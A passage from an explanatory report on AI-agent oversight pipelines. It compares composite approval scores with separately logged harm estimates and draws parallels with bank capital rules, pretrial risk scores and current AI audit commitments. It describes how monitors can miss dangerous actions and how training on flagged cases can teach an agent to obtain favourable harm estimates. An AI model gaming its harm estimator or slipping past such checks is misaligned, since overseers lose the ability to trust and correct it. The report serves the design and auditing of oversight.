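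Even a successful test wouldn't reveal what the pipeline predicted. The pipeline that halves the harm and doubles the weight has an internal figure of 8 for action A, but a probe fitted to real outcomes would learn to double that and report 16. Raising the probe's figure by 8 hours would again lower the score by 8, so the auditor would find the same effective weight as when testing from outside. The probe's estimate can be well calibrated, but it is the auditor's own and doesn't commit the developers to anything.

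Nadaf reports that patching all 64 components for one pair of answers took about 30 minutes, compared with 10 seconds for attribution. Both methods require the network's weights, so outsiders can't use them on proprietary reward models unless the developer cooperates.

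## Which uses favour which design

An auditor who tests a composite score from outside can learn how heavily it weights harm, but not how much harm the pipeline predicted. People can order a review queue without that prediction, for example, but they need it to enforce a limit on harm.

| Use | Better design | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a review queue | Composite | Only the order matters |
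| Fast automatic approval | Composite | One quick check per action |
| Training reward | Composite, plus a held-out harm estimate | Training needs a single number |
| Outside audit of harm predictions | Separate | A composite score doesn't predict harm |
| Incident investigation | Separate | Missed harm and accepted harm need different fixes |
| Explaining or appealing a decision | Separate | People can dispute a specific figure |
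| Changing policy or serving different customers | Separate | Only λ has to change |
| Enforcing a hard limit | Separate | The limit applies to H |
| Reporting risk to a regulator | Separate | Expected harms add up across actions |

### Uses that need only an order or a verdict

Reviewers can't look at everything, so a queue should start with the actions where a review is likely to save the most. Sorting by how close each score is to the cut-off doesn't do this. For example, actions A and B both score +4, but the typical error in the score is 8.5 hours for A and 2.1 for B. If the true scores are normally distributed around the estimates, a perfect review of A saves about 1.8 hours on average, because it stops the action whenever the true score is negative. A perfect review of B saves about a minute. If a review takes ten minutes, only A is worth reviewing.

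Developers can train a composite score on past reviews to predict these savings, and it would put A first without estimating V or H. The Indian health programme faced a similar ranking problem in choosing which mothers to phone. Decision-focused learning seemed to do better there, although the direct comparison wasn't conclusive.

The main advantage of a composite score for fast approval is speed. If a fast moderation system like WildGuard checked all 720 actions in the Codex snapshot and sent the most suspicious 5 percent to a slow one like SafetyAnalyst, the checks would take a little over 6 minutes in total, compared with 73 minutes if the slow system checked them all. The other 684 actions would then have no harm estimate, so an auditor couldn't tell what the fast system was missing. Sending a random 2 percent of those 684 to the slow system as well would add about a minute and a half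 and give the auditor a sample of harm estimates.

A training reward also has to be a single number. A judge can give it directly, or developers can build it from grouped criteria, and the two methods worked about equally well in the medical experiments. To check the result of either method, developers need a harm estimate that was not used in training.

### Uses that need the harm figure

For an auditor to check harm predictions, the log should give the probability and severity as well as H, define the harmful event, and state the period the prediction covers. Suppose the 2 percent for action A covers outages within a month, but the auditor counts only those on the first day. If half of the outages come later, an accurate estimate will look twice as high as it should be. The log also needs a timestamp from before the action ran, so that nobody can revise the prediction afterwards.

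After an outage, an investigator wants to know whether the harm model underestimated the danger or the pipeline approved the action despite a high estimate. If the log records a V of 20 and an H of 16, the estimated harm was high, and the operators may need a higher λ. A V of 4.5 and an H of 0.5 give the same score, but in that case the harm model probably needs fixing. The estimated probability also indicates how surprising the outage was. If 1,000 actions each had a 2 percent chance of causing an outage, a single outage is fewer than expected. If each had a 0.001 percent chance, the chance of any outage was about 1 percent, so a single one is good evidence that the estimates were too low.

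Separate estimates also make an appeal more specific. Suppose the pipeline uses a λ of 2 and blocks action A. The developer points out that a recent backup would limit the loss from an outage to 100 hours of work instead of 800. Expected harm falls from 16 hours to 2, the score rises from −12 to +16, and the reviewer can allow the action without reconsidering anything else. With a composite score, the developer can add the fact about the backup and ask for a new score, but can't tell whether the first score already reflected it. For minor, reversible actions, it may be simpler to let a person decide again from scratch.

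Customers with different tolerances can share one pair of estimates and choose their own λ. A composite score can serve them too if it takes the customer's tolerance as an input, as *SAFETY SENTRY*'s guard did with profiles of cautious and permissive users. But developers then have to collect verdicts for a range of tolerances, and the score may be unreliable for a customer whose tolerance falls outside that range.

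Some hard limits do not require an estimate. If an agent must never delete a shared database, a rule that blocks the command is more reliable than either design. An estimated H is useful for limits that no list of commands can express, such as a maximum of 10 hours of expected harm.

A regulator is likely to care about total harm. If a pipeline allows 1,000 actions like A and 9,000 like B in a month, their expected harm is 16,000 + 9,000 = 25,000 hours. Adding up composite scores gives 40,000 hours of net benefit, which doesn't show how much damage to expect. The harm total is an average, though, so it doesn't show how bad a single month could be. If all 9,000 packages came from one supplier, the expected harm would be the same, but the worst month would be far worse, because an attack on that supplier could make thousands of packages malicious at once. The report should therefore also describe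 which harms could happen together.

### Mixed designs

An organisation with several of these uses can combine the two designs. The simplest way is to use a composite score to choose which actions to allow, then check a separate H against a limit.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Composite score | +4 | +4 |
| Verdict from the score alone | Allow | Allow |
| Harm estimate, H | 16 | 1 |
| Within a limit of 10 hours? | No | Yes |
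| Final decision | Send to a human | Allow |

The veto separates two actions that the score treats alike, and an auditor can test the part of the pipeline that separates them. The veto requires a second model with its own harm labels. Operators can save computing time by running this model only on actions the score would allow, but the log would then have no H for actions the score blocks.

Errors in H weaken the veto, but a safety margin helps. Requiring the estimate to be at most two thirds of the limit would reduce the chance that action A passes the veto from about 25 percent to about 11 percent, but it would also send people more actions whose true harm is between 6.7 and 10 hours.

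The veto also adds little protection if it fails on the same actions as the score. Suppose the score wrongly allows 5 percent of dangerous actions and the veto misses 25 percent of them. If the failures are independent, 1.25 percent of dangerous actions get past both. If the veto misses everything the score misses, 5 percent still do. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US agencies, addresses the same problem in banking. It advises banks to assess the risk from all their models together, because shared data, assumptions or methods can affect several at once.

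Developers can use less compute by training one network with two heads, one for the composite score and one for H. Joint training improved both kinds of output in the reward-model experiments. But the heads are then more likely to share errors, and retraining the network to improve the score can also change H. The developers would have to recheck H after every update, or freeze the shared part of the network and retrain only the score's head. H affects the decision only if the pipeline has a rule that uses it, such as the veto.

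A third option is an independent harm estimator whose output developers log but never train against. The pipeline acts on its usual score, and people review the cases where the score favours an action but the estimator predicts serious harm. Suppose the score would allow 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the estimator flags 75 of those and 2 percent of the rest. People would review 273 actions, about one in four of them dangerous.

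The reviewers would not see the other 25 dangerous actions, because both systems approved them. A random sample of 300 of the 9,727 unflagged actions would probably include one or none of these. If it included none, the auditor could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that less than about 1 percent of the unflagged actions were dangerous. That could still be nearly 100 actions, so this design is better at catching disagreements between the systems than at showing that few dangerous actions remain.

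This design takes the most staff time. Developers may also want to train on the reviewed disagreements, which show where the score fails. But those examples were selected using the estimator, so training on them indirectly teaches the agent to get favourable estimates.

### Separate estimates in bank capital rules

Banks have reported separate estimates of probability and severity to their supervisors for many years. The Basel Framework, the international standard on which countries base their bank capital rules, lets approved banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against loans. In the advanced version, a bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year (PD), the share of the debt it would lose (LGD) and the amount owed at that point (EAD). The expected loss is

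PD × LGD × EAD

A €1 million loan with a 1 percent probability of default and a 40 percent loss given default has an expected loss of €4,000. Another formula uses the same estimates to calculate the capital needed for unusually bad years.

The framework requires banks to rate the borrower's chance of default separately from the features of the loan that affect the loss. Banks must regularly compare actual default rates with the estimated probability of default (PD) for each grade, and those that estimate loss given default (LGD) must do the same for losses. A bank therefore can't excuse a PD that was too low by pointing out that its LGD was too high.

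The rules also deal with the multiplication problem that made the database pipeline underestimate harm. A bank's estimate of loss given default (LGD) must be at least the average loss across past defaults, and higher if losses tend to be worse when many borrowers default. In the simpler, foundation version, banks estimate the probability of default but supervisors set LGD. For rare harms, a regulator of AI agents could similarly let developers estimate how often an action goes wrong while the regulator sets the severity.

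Evidence from banking suggests that separate estimates make errors visible but don't prevent them. When the Basel Committee compared 32 large banks in 2013, it found that they mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but differed on the levels of probability of default and loss given default. For outlying banks, these differences could move a capital ratio of 10 percent by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that the estimates of default probability German banks used for regulatory purposes were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates.

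The banks had a reason to be optimistic, since lower estimates meant they could hold less capital. AI developers would have a similar incentive if a regulator capped H. In 2017, the Basel Committee responded by setting minimum values for PD and LGD and barring banks from estimating LGD for large companies. The committee could target those changes because it knew which estimates varied, and a single score per loan would have given it much less information.

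### Separate scores in pretrial release

US courts provide a precedent for publishing the combination rule. Many of them use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by the foundation now called Arnold Ventures, when deciding whether to release someone before trial. The PSA uses nine factors, including age, pending charges and previous failures to appear in court. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes/no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. The factors and their weights are public.

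Local officials write a table, called a release conditions matrix, that recommends conditions for each combination of these PSA scores. One county might set no conditions for a person with scores of 3 and 4, while its neighbour requires a monthly meeting with a court officer. Either county can change its policy without changing the scores, and a defence lawyer can challenge the record behind a score or the recommended condition.

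But the PSA doesn't estimate the value of release, which may let someone keep a job or care for children. Officials have to account for that value in the matrix, which shows the resulting policy but not how much weight they gave to liberty. The scores are also grades rather than probabilities, so an auditor has to find out how often people who score 4 miss court in a particular county, and the rate may be different elsewhere.

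The scores predict moderately well. DeMichele and colleagues tested them on Kentucky cases in 2018 and found an accuracy of about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is less clear that the scores improve decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge received the PSA's report. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, by Imai, Greiner and colleagues, the report had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards.

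That trial compared the PSA with no report, not with a single combined score, so it doesn't show which format works better. It does suggest that separate scores may have little effect if the person who receives them makes the same decisions as before. An oversight pipeline that applies its combination rule automatically avoids this problem, but one that sends H to a human reviewer may not.

### What audits currently require

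Leading AI companies have recently promised outside audits, but not component scores. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

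Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to each form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes controls that monitor models' alignment and prevent the models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.

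The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the auditor will assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". That standard depends on what the company intended, so if a company designs its pipeline to block every action with a composite score below zero, an auditor can confirm that it does so without learning anything about the pipeline's harm predictions. The minimum standards due in January could close this gap if the companies chose to include logged harm estimates.

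The choice of auditor is also open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the omission matters for harm estimates too. For example, an auditor who helped design the harm model shouldn't test it.

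In the EU, *Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations where the system may present a risk, and support monitoring after its release. The most detailed requirements are for certain biometric identification systems, which must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention component scores. These duties apply from December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others. Many coding agents may fall outside the high-risk category.

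Calls for fuller logs don't necessarily involve harm estimates either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight, which a log of system events may not capture. An investigator would want records of these as well as H, since a correct harm estimate is little use if nobody was responsible for acting on it.

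The revised US guidance on model risk comes closer to requiring a check on predictions. The Federal Reserve describes "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what happened. A bank with separate estimates could compare H with actual damage. A bank with a composite score could also do this by comparing the score with the average net benefit of the allowed actions, as long as it could measure both savings and damage. The guidance is not binding, applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore doesn't cover the pipelines discussed here, although banks may still borrow its methods.

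The EU's code for the most advanced general-purpose models comes closest to requiring component scores. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers systemic risks, the large-scale dangers a model could pose. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each risk and include the estimates in a report to the EU's AI Office. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this kind of risk modelling and estimation a major advance on what companies do now.

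The code's demands are limited. A company may give its estimate as a single word such as "moderate", which no incident count could contradict. It can also base its decision to release a model mainly on what the model can do, because the code's risk tiers must include capabilities but need not include estimates of harm. Few companies are likely to have these duties. In their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say they drafted the rules for about 5 to 15 providers.

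The code also covers a model's overall risk, not the risk of each action. Even if a company estimated a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe costing billions of euros, outsiders would have at most one outcome to compare with that estimate. An oversight pipeline makes thousands of smaller predictions, many of which an auditor can check within weeks. Companies could submit the results to the AI Office as evidence of how accurate their harm estimates are, but a good record on database outages would be weak evidence that their estimates for catastrophes are accurate.
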